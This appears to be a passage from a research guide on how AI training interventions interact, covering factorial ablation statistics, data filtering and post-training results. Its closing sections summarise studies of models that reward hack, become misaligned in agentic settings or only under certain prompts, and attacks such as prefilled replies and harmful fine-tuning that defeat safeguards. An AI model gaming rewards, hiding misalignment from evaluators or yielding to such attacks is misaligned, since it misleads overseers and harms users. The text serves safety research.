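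Averaged over the 16 recipes, mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks) lowered the loss by 0.098. The Muon optimiser lowered it by 0.051, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a recurrent memory lowered it by 0.037, and extra normalisation lowered it by 0.019. A gate on the attention layers had almost no average effect. The largest pairwise interaction was between Muon and the hybrid. If higher-order interactions are negligible, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 without Muon but by only 0.024 with it. The recipe with all five changes was still the best of the 16, so this partial redundancy was no reason to drop Muon or the hybrid.

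The gate shows how adding components one at a time can mislead. On the bare recipe it lowered the loss by 0.019, as much as normalisation did on average, so a developer who tested it only there would have kept it. The half fraction cannot settle whether to remove the gate from the full recipe either, because that would leave four changes, and none of the fraction's 16 recipes contains exactly four.

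The bare recipe is one extra run outside the half fraction, so it can also be used to check the assumption that higher-order interactions are negligible. The main effects and pairwise interactions that Sengupta estimated with the same seed predict that the gate alone would change the loss by about +0.001, but the measured change was −0.019. This gap is about four standard errors, given Sengupta's estimate of the variation between runs. Some interactions among three or more components are therefore probably not negligible, and the pairwise figures are approximate.

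### Why interactions need more runs

Suppose a developer trains n runs of each recipe in a 2×2 design, and the outcome varies between runs of the same recipe with variance s². If the runs are independent, the average for each recipe has variance s²/n. The main effect of the first intervention, averaged over both settings of the second, is

½[(ȳ₁₁ − ȳ₀₁) + (ȳ₁₀ − ȳ₀₀)],

where ȳ is the average outcome for a recipe. The variances of the four averages add up to 4s²/n, and the factor of ½ divides this by four, so the main effect has variance s²/n. The interaction contrast combines the same four averages without this factor, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is twice as large.

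An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs 4 times as many runs for the same precision relative to its size, and an interaction half as large needs 16 times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). In his example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size.

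The factor of 4 depends on how the effects are defined. Some software, and Sengupta's tables, report half of the interaction contrast, which has the same variance as a main effect. The blog post *is the power to test an interaction effect* (2019) points out that an interaction and a main effect of equal size on that scale are equally easy to detect. But an interaction of 3 on that scale is a contrast of 6, so halving the contrast doesn't make the data more informative. The comparison also changes if "effect" means the result of adding one intervention to the bare recipe, ȳ₁₀ − ȳ₀₀. That difference has variance 2s²/n, so an interaction contrast of equal size needs only twice as many runs.

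In the first section's invented example of complementarity, filtering lowered the toxic count by 6 alone and by 9 after fine-tuning, so its averaged effect was −7.5 and the contrast was −3. If the count has a standard deviation of 2 between runs, three seeds per recipe give standard errors of about 1.2 for the averaged effect and 2.3 for the contrast. These 12 runs would be enough to show that filtering works, but not to distinguish complementarity from additivity. Detecting the contrast with 80% probability would take 14 seeds per recipe, or 56 runs.

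Factorial designs estimate interactions more precisely with the same number of runs. In the 16-run design with each intervention alone and every pair, each interaction contrast uses four runs and has variance 4s². In the half fraction, each contrast uses all 16 runs, four in each of its four averages, so the variance is s². The first design would need four times as many runs to match this.

### Training seeds and evaluation noise

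The variance s² has two sources. Retraining with a new seed produces a different model, and evaluating one model twice can produce different scores because its replies are random. If the first source has variance σₜ² and a single evaluation has variance σₑ², then averaging m evaluations of each of n models leaves a variance of

(σₜ² + σₑ²/m) / n.

Extra evaluations reduce only the second term. A developer who samples a million replies from one model per recipe would measure those models' behaviour very precisely, but still wouldn't know whether another run of the same recipe would produce a model that behaves differently.

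Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured variation from training and from evaluation separately. They evaluated one fine-tuned model five times and fine-tuned five models on the same data with different seeds. When replies were generated deterministically, any spread between the five models had to come from training. When replies were sampled randomly, both sources contributed, and in the most extreme case the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Evaluation noise alone can be substantial. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once gave 7.6% of prompts the wrong safe-or-unsafe label.

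In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building five new datasets to improve accuracy. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for their benchmark, ±3.4 points, covers only the choice of test questions. They calculated that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe. By the same formula, an interaction contrast of 6.3 points would take 21 seeds for each of four recipes, or 84 runs. However, three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variance, and the low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter.

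The random variation a developer can measure also depends on which training stage they repeat. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small models gave in to prompts designed to defeat their safety training. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would therefore miss the variation between pretraining runs, which is the larger of the two random components.

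Estimating the noise without repeating runs is risky. Sengupta at first had only one seed, and had to infer the noise from the spread of the 15 estimated effects, assuming that most were really zero. This gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.020, while repeated runs later gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real and the method had counted them as noise. Only three main effects stood out under that estimate, whereas normalisation and several pairwise interactions also stood out under the lower one.

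Matching seeds across recipes can reduce the noise without adding runs. If a seed raises the outcome by the same amount in all four recipes, that effect cancels in the contrast. More generally, if outcomes from the same seed have correlation ρ, the contrast's variance is 4s²(1 − ρ)/n. Matching may help little if the recipes differ so much that a seed that does well under one doesn't tend to do well under another. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), which studied what a model retains from a single pretraining document, used four conditions at each of eight seeds, for a total of 32 pretraining runs. It fixed its contrast, metric and statistical test before any of the runs that would test them existed.

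### What else changes when a component is removed

An ablation is easy to interpret only if it changes one thing. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a chemical example in which every high-temperature run also has less catalyst, so no analysis can separate the two effects. Removing a component from a training recipe often creates the same problem.

Removing data leaves fewer tokens to train on. If a toxicity filter discards a tenth of the text and the developer trains on the rest, the comparison measures the combined effect of removing toxic pages and training on less text. Drawing more text from the remaining sources keeps the total constant, but the comparison then measures the effect of replacing toxic pages with more of everything else. Replacing them with harmless pages on similar subjects comes closest to isolating the effect of toxicity. The first two comparisons may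 still be more useful to a developer deciding whether to use the filter, if using it would change the training data in one of those ways.

Fraser and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models less safe. They kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones the model itself had generated. Fine-tuning on these answers reduced safety much less. Both versions went through the same procedure, so the harm probably came from content in the human-written answers that was new to the model, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

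When several sources share a fixed token budget, no source can change alone. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, treat the problem as statisticians treat recipes for food or chemicals, where the ingredients' shares must sum to 1. Their model of the loss is

E(Y) = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where xᵢ is the share of source i and the second sum runs over pairs of sources. They fitted it to 512 small models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. The pairwise terms clearly improved the fit. The four largest were all between general web text and a specialised source: scientific papers, biomedical articles, legal opinions or code. Each of these specialised sources looked unhelpful in the additive part of the model but lowered the loss in combination with web text.

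Mao and Du interpret this as complementarity, but some of the pattern may mean only that a language model should be trained on less than 100% web text. Diminishing returns to web text would add a positive multiple of its squared share to the loss. Because the shares sum to 1, xᵢ² equals xᵢ minus the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all the other sources, so this term would appear in the loss model as negative interactions between web text and every other source. Web text did have negative interactions with at least ten of the 16 others.

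Developers usually tune settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for the full recipe. Every ablated recipe then runs with settings that weren't chosen for it. Suppose two interventions have additive effects on a score where higher is better, and poor settings lower the score of each of the three ablated recipes by 2 points. The contrast is then +2 instead of 0, which looks like complementarity.

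In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive documents. The original dataset was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. They recommend tuning the settings separately for each dataset before comparing them, as developers do before a large run. Every recipe then needs an equal tuning budget, which greatly increases the compute required. Their project took more than 20,000 training runs.

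Retuning measures how much an intervention improves the best model the developer could build, which is useful for planning the next recipe. An auditor who wants to know what caused an existing model's behaviour needs the original settings, because a retuned comparison attributes some of the effect of the new settings to the intervention.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

Few developers can afford 16 full-sized pretraining runs, let alone 84. Most developers instead train small *proxy models* and assume that the results carry over to large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training models of different sizes on ten datasets. On six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses across the training datasets with those of a 760-million-parameter model. The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies, trained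 with 175 times less compute, generally correlated highly with the large model's, even on some tasks where the proxies did no better than random guessing. The losses of the smallest proxies, trained with 370 times less compute, still correlated well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

These results are weaker support for ablations than they may seem, because the ten datasets were very different from each other. They included books, Wikipedia, code documentation and text selected to hurt performance. A proxy can rank such datasets correctly and still fail to detect the effect of a modest filter. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose training data for the large model, the benefit began to fall once the proxies used a quarter of the large model's compute.

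Wang and colleagues got less encouraging results with 23 datasets that differed in more realistic ways, including six that each left out one source. They compared the proxies' ranking of the datasets with that of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. It rose above 0.92 when the proxies used much smaller learning rates.

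The small learning rate may be a poor choice for finding interactions, though. Like small doses, it makes effects nearly additive by shrinking the interactions between data sources relative to their separate effects. In a single training step, these interactions enter through a term proportional to the square of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues want to suppress this term because it makes rankings unstable. Their method may therefore rank whole datasets well but hide the interactions between the sources within them.

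Interactions are generally harder to transfer from small models to large ones. If the large model's outcome were exactly a + b times the small model's for every recipe, the constant a would cancel and the large model's contrast would be b times the small one's. Real outcomes scatter around such a line. If the scatter has variance r² for each recipe, it adds a variance of 4r² to the contrast, for the same reason that the contrast has more noise than a main effect. A high rank correlation is even weaker evidence that an interaction will transfer, because two models can rank four recipes identically and have contrasts of opposite sign, as with the changes of scale in the previous section.

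Mao and Du provide some direct evidence that interactions can transfer. They fitted their equation to models with only 1 million parameters, then used it to predict how 64 mixtures would rank by loss in models with 1 billion. The rank correlation was 0.879 with additive terms alone and 0.975 with pairwise terms. The interactions fitted to the small models therefore helped predict the ranking for models a thousand times larger, although the additive terms already gave most of it. In their simulations, a better choice of mixtures saved about a quarter of the 512 proxy runs, but the simulated data came from their own fitted equation, which favours a design optimised for equations of that form.

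All three studies measured loss or benchmark accuracy in pretrained models. Safety behaviour is harder to study in small models, because a very small model may not follow instructions well enough to refuse or comply meaningfully, and because the sign of an interaction can depend on model size, as in the earlier example of agent scaffolding. A reasonable compromise is to use a half fraction of small models to find the pairs of interventions most likely to interact, then train all four recipes for the most important pair at two larger sizes. If the contrast changes sign between those sizes, the developer has no basis for extrapolating it to the full model.

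## Data filtering combined with post-training

Developers often filter pretraining data and then give the model safety training. For Beam, Reflection removed sexual content and unneeded personal data from the pretraining corpus before the safety training described earlier, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Whether filtering is still worthwhile when safety training follows depends on how the two interact. It seems that filtering toxic language can backfire, while filtering dangerous scientific knowledge gives protection that post-training does not.

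### Removing toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. C4 is a collection of web pages already cleaned of most toxic text, and 4chan is an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the amount of 4chan so that it made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the corpus. They trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds.

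They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO change the model's weights. Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful. *Activation steering* shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, without changing the weights. Li and colleagues applied it to 30 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They call all four methods post-training, although prompting and steering involve no training.

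The models continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a dataset of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. An automated rater scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares clean data with 10% toxic data. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Treatment | Clean data | 10% toxic data | Effect of removing the toxic data | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
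| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | −8.10 | |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | +3.05 | +11.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | +1.65 | +9.75 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | +11.41 | +19.51 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | +20.05 | +28.15 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | +17.19 | +25.29 |

Removing the toxic data makes an untreated model less toxic but makes every treated model more toxic. This is a crossing interaction, even though each treatment's effect has the same sign with or without that data. DPO, for example, lowers toxicity by 22.05 points when the toxic data is kept and by 2.54 points when it is removed.

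An additive forecast would have predicted about half the measured score. The baseline, an untreated model trained on toxic data, scored 49.50. Filtering alone lowers this by 8.10 and DPO alone by 22.05, so the forecast for both together is 19.35, but the measured score was 38.86. Shapley values would also hide the interaction. Filtering's value averages its effect without DPO (−8.10) and with DPO (+11.41), giving about +1.7, which makes filtering look almost irrelevant despite its large effects in both directions.

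The same pattern appeared on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Removing the toxic data lowered the untreated score by 14.93 points but raised the treated scores by 2.22 points (supervised fine-tuning) to 16.65 points (DPO).

Filtering alone gave 41.40, supervised fine-tuning alone 37.62 and both together 39.27. The result for fine-tuning is weak because, with only two runs per mixture, the 1.65-point difference between the last two scores could easily be noise. It is safer to interpret filtering and fine-tuning as redundant. The fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions, web questions and code rather than examples of avoiding toxicity, which may be why fine-tuning did so little for the clean model.

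Adding toxic data reduced toxicity only up to a point. As the toxic share rose from 0 to 20% in steps of 5 percentage points, the Toxigen score after DPO fell from 38.86 to 33.91, 27.45 and 26.88, then rose to 29.34. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. The effect of a filter therefore depends on how much toxic data it removes. After DPO, cutting the toxic share from 20% to 10% lowered toxicity by 1.89 points, but cutting it from 10% to zero raised it by 11.41. A developer who tested only a partial filter could wrongly conclude that a stricter one would reduce toxicity further.

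### Why toxic data could make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They measure a concept's *entanglement* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. The measure is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with, or points exactly opposite to, another one. Pushing activations away from an entangled toxicity direction also disturbs whatever concepts overlap with it. If the model has seen more toxic text, toxicity may get a more distinct direction, which would let a treatment suppress it with less damage.

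They first tested this idea in a very small transformer that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions. The features came from three simple sequence generators with four states each. Even when spread as evenly as possible, 12 directions in four dimensions have an entanglement of about 0.43. They reduced the data from one generator by varying amounts and trained the network with ten seeds at each setting. When that generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of around 0.8.

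In Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues used *probes*, simple linear classifiers that classify statements as toxic or harmless from the activations of a single attention head. Average accuracy across all heads was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain is small, but the toxic-data model also had more heads on which probes were especially accurate, and steering works best on such heads. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained on 4chan, compared with about 6 in the clean one.

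These findings fit the explanation but don't establish it. Probe accuracy measures how well a model separates toxic from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts. The explanation also doesn't account for the reversal, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose, even after steered toxicity had started to increase again. Something else must limit the benefit, and Li and colleagues leave open how a concept's frequency relates to how easily it can be steered.

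### How far the toxicity result can be trusted

Strong steering produced the lowest score, 2.63, but it also damaged the model. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 46%. In the clean model, steering at the same nominal strength raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88, and this probability fell by about 24%. Some of the apparent reduction in toxicity may therefore come from the model no longer writing well.

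A fairer comparison holds the loss roughly equal. On Toxigen, the toxic-data model still does better. Weak steering gave it a score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while strong steering only brought the clean model to 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears at higher losses, where medium steering gave the toxic-data model 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and strong steering gave the clean model 13.33 at 2.88. DPO is better evidence for the change of sign, because it left the two models with almost the same loss (2.73 with toxic data and 2.71 without) and a large difference in toxicity on both tests.

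The amount of clean text was constant, so the models with more toxic data trained on more text in total, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% to 25.7 billion at 25%. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. The extra text probably doesn't explain the toxicity result, since the untreated model with 10% toxic data had a slightly higher loss than the clean one.

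*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) shows how to check for this kind of removal confound. Removing the toxic sentences, 3.39% of a small corpus, reduced social bias significantly and performance slightly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences reduced performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from the loss of toxicity rather than the loss of text. A similar control for Li and colleagues' experiment would train a second model with the 4chan posts replaced by the same amount of harmless forum text, then apply DPO to both models.

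The choice of data also limits the result, because posts from a single notorious forum are probably easier to recognise as a category than the scattered insults and slurs that a web filter removes. Li and colleagues chose the 10% mixture after seeing where steering worked best, which tends to exaggerate its advantage, although the 5% and 15% mixtures also beat clean data after DPO. A model of this size, trained on about 20 billion tokens, may also need more examples of toxicity than a much larger model would to represent it clearly.

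The evidence is weaker for harmful requests than for toxic language. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for adversarial prompts on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the search succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the toxic-data model. If the results for the two models are independent, this 7.5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

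### Mixed results from 2026

A similar change of sign appeared in a model seven times larger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining data that describe AI systems behaving badly affect models. They asked 6.9-billion-parameter models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios involving topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, a model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, at about 1% of the data, raised it to 51%.

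All the models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on the extra misalignment documents chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because early exposure makes a behaviour easier to target later, as Li and colleagues propose.

This evidence is suggestive but does not amount to a replication. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had not written matching documents, the extra documents had no effect before post-training. The published error bars cover eight ways of formatting the questions, not repeated training runs. Tice and colleagues also found that some other ways of adding misalignment documents did leave models worse after post-training. In their main comparison, adding documents about AI systems behaving well was the most effective data change. With a system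 prompt asking for good behaviour, the resulting model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. A developer deciding whether to remove bad examples should therefore also test adding good ones.

*DANGERLENS* (2026) reports the opposite effect from early exposure to harmful data. After safety alignment, its 0.5-billion-parameter models almost never complied with harmful requests, whether or not they had seen harmful data beforehand. When they were then fine-tuned on 200 to 1,000 harmful examples, the models with earlier exposure complied more often than the others, by 2.7 to 7.0 percentage points after adjusting for their starting rates. Each condition had three runs, and the smallest gap, at 1,000 examples, is within the noise.

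These results may be compatible because they concern different outcomes. Li and colleagues measured how toxic a model was after treatment, while *DANGERLENS* measured how easily further training could undo the treatment. A model with a clear representation of harmful behaviour might be easier to push in either direction. If so, the earlier exposure would help a company that controls its model and hurt one that releases the weights for anyone to fine-tune. However, nobody has shown this in a single experiment, and the two studies used different kinds of harmful data.

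Pretraining data can also make a model's behaviour harder to change later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models trained on safety-related text instead of web text at the end of pretraining lost less of their refusal behaviour after the same later training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on factual knowledge. The researchers wanted models that lacked specialised biology knowledge related to biological weapons, and they measured this knowledge with harmless proxy questions. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms.

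The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in a smaller, higher-quality corpus used at the end of pretraining. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way, but used a classifier to double-check the flagged documents in the smaller corpus and removed 4.96% of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. This avoids the difference in training length that complicates Li and colleagues' result.

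The researchers also applied *circuit-breaking*, a post-training method meant to disrupt a model's processing of harmful text. It trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces activations perpendicular to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. In the paper's section on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards together, the researchers describe filtering and circuit-breaking as complementary. The section presents most of these results as graphs, but the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives exact scores. The table shows the percentage of proxy questions answered correctly, so lower scores are safer.

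| Test | Neither | Strong filter | Circuit-breaking | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 29.49 | 25.00 | +3.11 |
| Completion | 36.34 | 24.44 | 29.09 | 26.12 | +8.93 |

In the completion test, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and take the most probable one, without showing it the four options together. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

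Both contrasts are positive, so on these tests the safeguards are redundant rather than complementary. The weak filter's contrasts are similar, at +4.95 and +7.25. But most of this redundancy is a floor effect. If the effects of the strong filter and circuit-breaking added, the combined model would score 21.9% on multiple choice and 17.2% on completion. A model with no knowledge should score about 25%, and the combined model could score below that only by systematically picking wrong answers. A combined score of exactly 25% would produce contrasts of +3.11 and +7.81. The remaining 1.1 points on the completion test are well within sampling error for about a thousand questions.

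The combined effect looks different when measured by accuracy above 25%, the chance level. On multiple choice, the strong filter alone leaves 58% of the above-chance accuracy, and circuit-breaking alone leaves 25%. If each safeguard removed the same fraction whether or not the other was present, the two together would leave 14%, for a score of 27.6%. The measured score is 25.0%, but with 868 questions the difference is too small to rule out 27.6%. The data therefore give no good evidence that the combination lowers accuracy on direct questions more than the separate effects predict.

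The paper calls data filtering and circuit-breaking complementary because some attacks defeat one but not the other. Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in the prompt. Filtered models did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer, but adding circuit-breaking prevented this. Further fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit-breaking, even when the training text had nothing to do with biology, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

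A developer can express this as an interaction by changing the outcome, for example to the highest score that an attacker can get by either supplying a passage or fine-tuning the model. Neither filtering nor circuit-breaking alone lowers this score much, because the attacker can supply a passage to a filtered model or fine-tune a circuit-broken one. Together they lower it substantially, so they are complementary for this outcome. The benefit disappears if the attacker can both fine-tune the model and supply a passage, since none of the models resisted that combination.

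This also shows the danger of choosing safeguards by their leave-one-out effects on an ordinary test. EleutherAI reports that adding the strong filter to a model with the stronger version of circuit-breaking, which includes adversarial training, changed the multiple-choice score from 27.42% to 27.76%. A developer who looked only at that comparison would drop the filter and lose most of the model's protection against fine-tuning.

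The side effects of the two safeguards were roughly additive. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.05% with neither safeguard. The strong filter alone lowered it by 0.5 points, circuit-breaking alone by 1.9, and the two together by 3.5. The combined drop was about one point larger than the sum of the separate drops, a difference too small to interpret without repeated training runs.

### A disposition and a body of knowledge

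Li and colleagues' finding that filtering made treated models worse is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*'s finding that it made models safer. Toxicity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and a model needs very little special information to write an insult. Even the model trained without 4chan scored 41.40 on Toxigen. Filtering can make toxic text rare in the training data, but it cannot make a model incapable of producing such text. It may instead leave the model with a poorer representation of toxicity, making later treatments less effective.

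Detailed scientific knowledge is different, because a model cannot easily improvise it from ordinary text. Filtering out the documents that contain it leaves post-training with much less to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses. The paper hypothesizes that exposure to bad examples helps only with dispositions, which, unlike scientific knowledge, don't depend on precise facts.

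They also ran a partial test using two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of complying with harmful requests. That fits the hypothesis, since complying with a request is also a disposition, but these models differ from the biology models in size, training data and filter. A cleaner test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and specialised knowledge from another, then apply the same post-training to models trained on each.

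Another objection to filtering knowledge is that a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their classifier marked individual medical tokens, so a filter could remove a few words and keep the rest of a page. In one version, the model could still read those tokens, but training ignored its predictions of them. Another version, called removal, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder in the text. Other models trained on data filtered the conventional way, by removing whole documents.

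The researchers then trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse consumer health questions and answer other questions normally. Models trained on data with the medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models whose input still included the medical tokens refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering also worked poorly, because the models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The refusal training used three seeds.

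If none of these models refused health questions before the refusal training, token removal and refusal training were complementary in producing correct refusals. They may still be redundant in preventing harm, because refusing prevents less harm when the model's medical answers would be useless anyway, and the token-filtered models were already about ten times less likely to answer medical questions correctly.

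Rathi and Radford explain why this doesn't conflict with the toxicity results. Words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so recognising toxicity requires understanding how people use them. A model trained without medical tokens has an easier task, because it can learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. If so, such a model should have trouble making distinctions within medicine, and the researchers found that it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering could therefore make it harder to train a model to answer some questions in a filtered field and refuse others.

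The argument for filtering knowledge also rests on the assumption that a model cannot work out the missing facts from the remaining data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world where this assumption fails, using texts about invented links between drugs and health outcomes. Saying that a drug causes a harmful outcome counts as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects, but naming a drug in reply to someone who wants to cause that outcome counts as unsafe. The researchers trained small models on different versions of the data and then fine-tuned all of them to refuse unsafe requests.

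Every model refused direct requests, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown no difference between the filters. But when an attacker wrote the first word of the reply, the model whose data contained no unsafe statements still gave unsafe answers 30.6% of the time. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, this rose to 43.2%. The model had learned that a drug causes an outcome and could work backwards from the outcome to the drug. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes from the data brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

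The same problem could affect a real filter if the remaining text implies what the filter removed. This was probably not a large problem for the biology questions tested in *Deep Ignorance*, since the models' accuracy on the completion test was near chance and stayed low under fine-tuning. A test of recalled facts is weaker evidence of what a more capable model could infer, so a developer who relies on filtering should also test questions whose answers follow from the text the filter kept.

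## Safety training, reinforcement learning and the order of steps

Post-training steps interact with one another as well as with the pretraining data. Each step starts from the model that earlier steps produced, so its effect can depend on which steps came before it and in what order. Effects come closest to adding up when the changes are small and concern different tasks, which is rarely true of safety training.

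### Repairing a model that learned to cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else models learn when they reward hack in realistic reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. After RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some *agentic* ones, in which the model acts on a task instead of only answering questions.

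Suppose reward hacking alone raises a misalignment score from 0 to 100, and safety training alone leaves it at 0. If the model gets both, and the score is 0 on the chat evaluations and 70 on the worst agentic one, the interaction contrasts are −100 and −30. Some interaction is inevitable, because safety training cannot remove misalignment that isn't there, but its size depends on the evaluation. A developer who removed reward hacking from the full recipe and tested only chat would find no change, and might wrongly conclude that reward hacking had done no lasting harm.

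MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement to the training prompt that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed. In evaluations without that statement, misalignment was 75 to 90% lower. Learning to cheat therefore produced four to ten times as much misalignment under the ordinary prompt. They propose that models learn from pretraining data to associate cheating with misalignment, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. If so, the misalignment results from the pretraining data, the prompt and the rewards together, and no fixed share of it can be attributed to the rewards.

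### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested similar repairs with supervised fine-tuning. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become misaligned on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After the second step, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they used a system prompt to request answers formatted as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without that prompt, and most of these answers came from two of the eight questions.

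Mixing insecure code and benign data in one training run left much more misalignment, mainly when the coding prompt was used. Without that prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With it, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. This suggests that benign data reduces misalignment more when it comes last, although the two experiments did not match the amounts of data. On some individual questions, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers less common, and six training runs at each of three mixtures indicated that this was not noise.

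Inoculation prompting can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used in training. With inoculation, most of the ten training runs produced models that did so at most 1% of the time. But when the system prompt repeated the inoculation statement, the rate was close to 100%. Whether inoculation appears to reduce or increase the behaviour therefore depends on the prompt used for testing.

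Anthropic's models may have avoided the worst of this because they trained on their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. In a different model, training data that included reasoning lowered misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%, but data with the reasoning stripped out lowered it to 6.3%, so much of the reduction did not come from the content of the reasoning. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the comparison with Anthropic's result is indirect.

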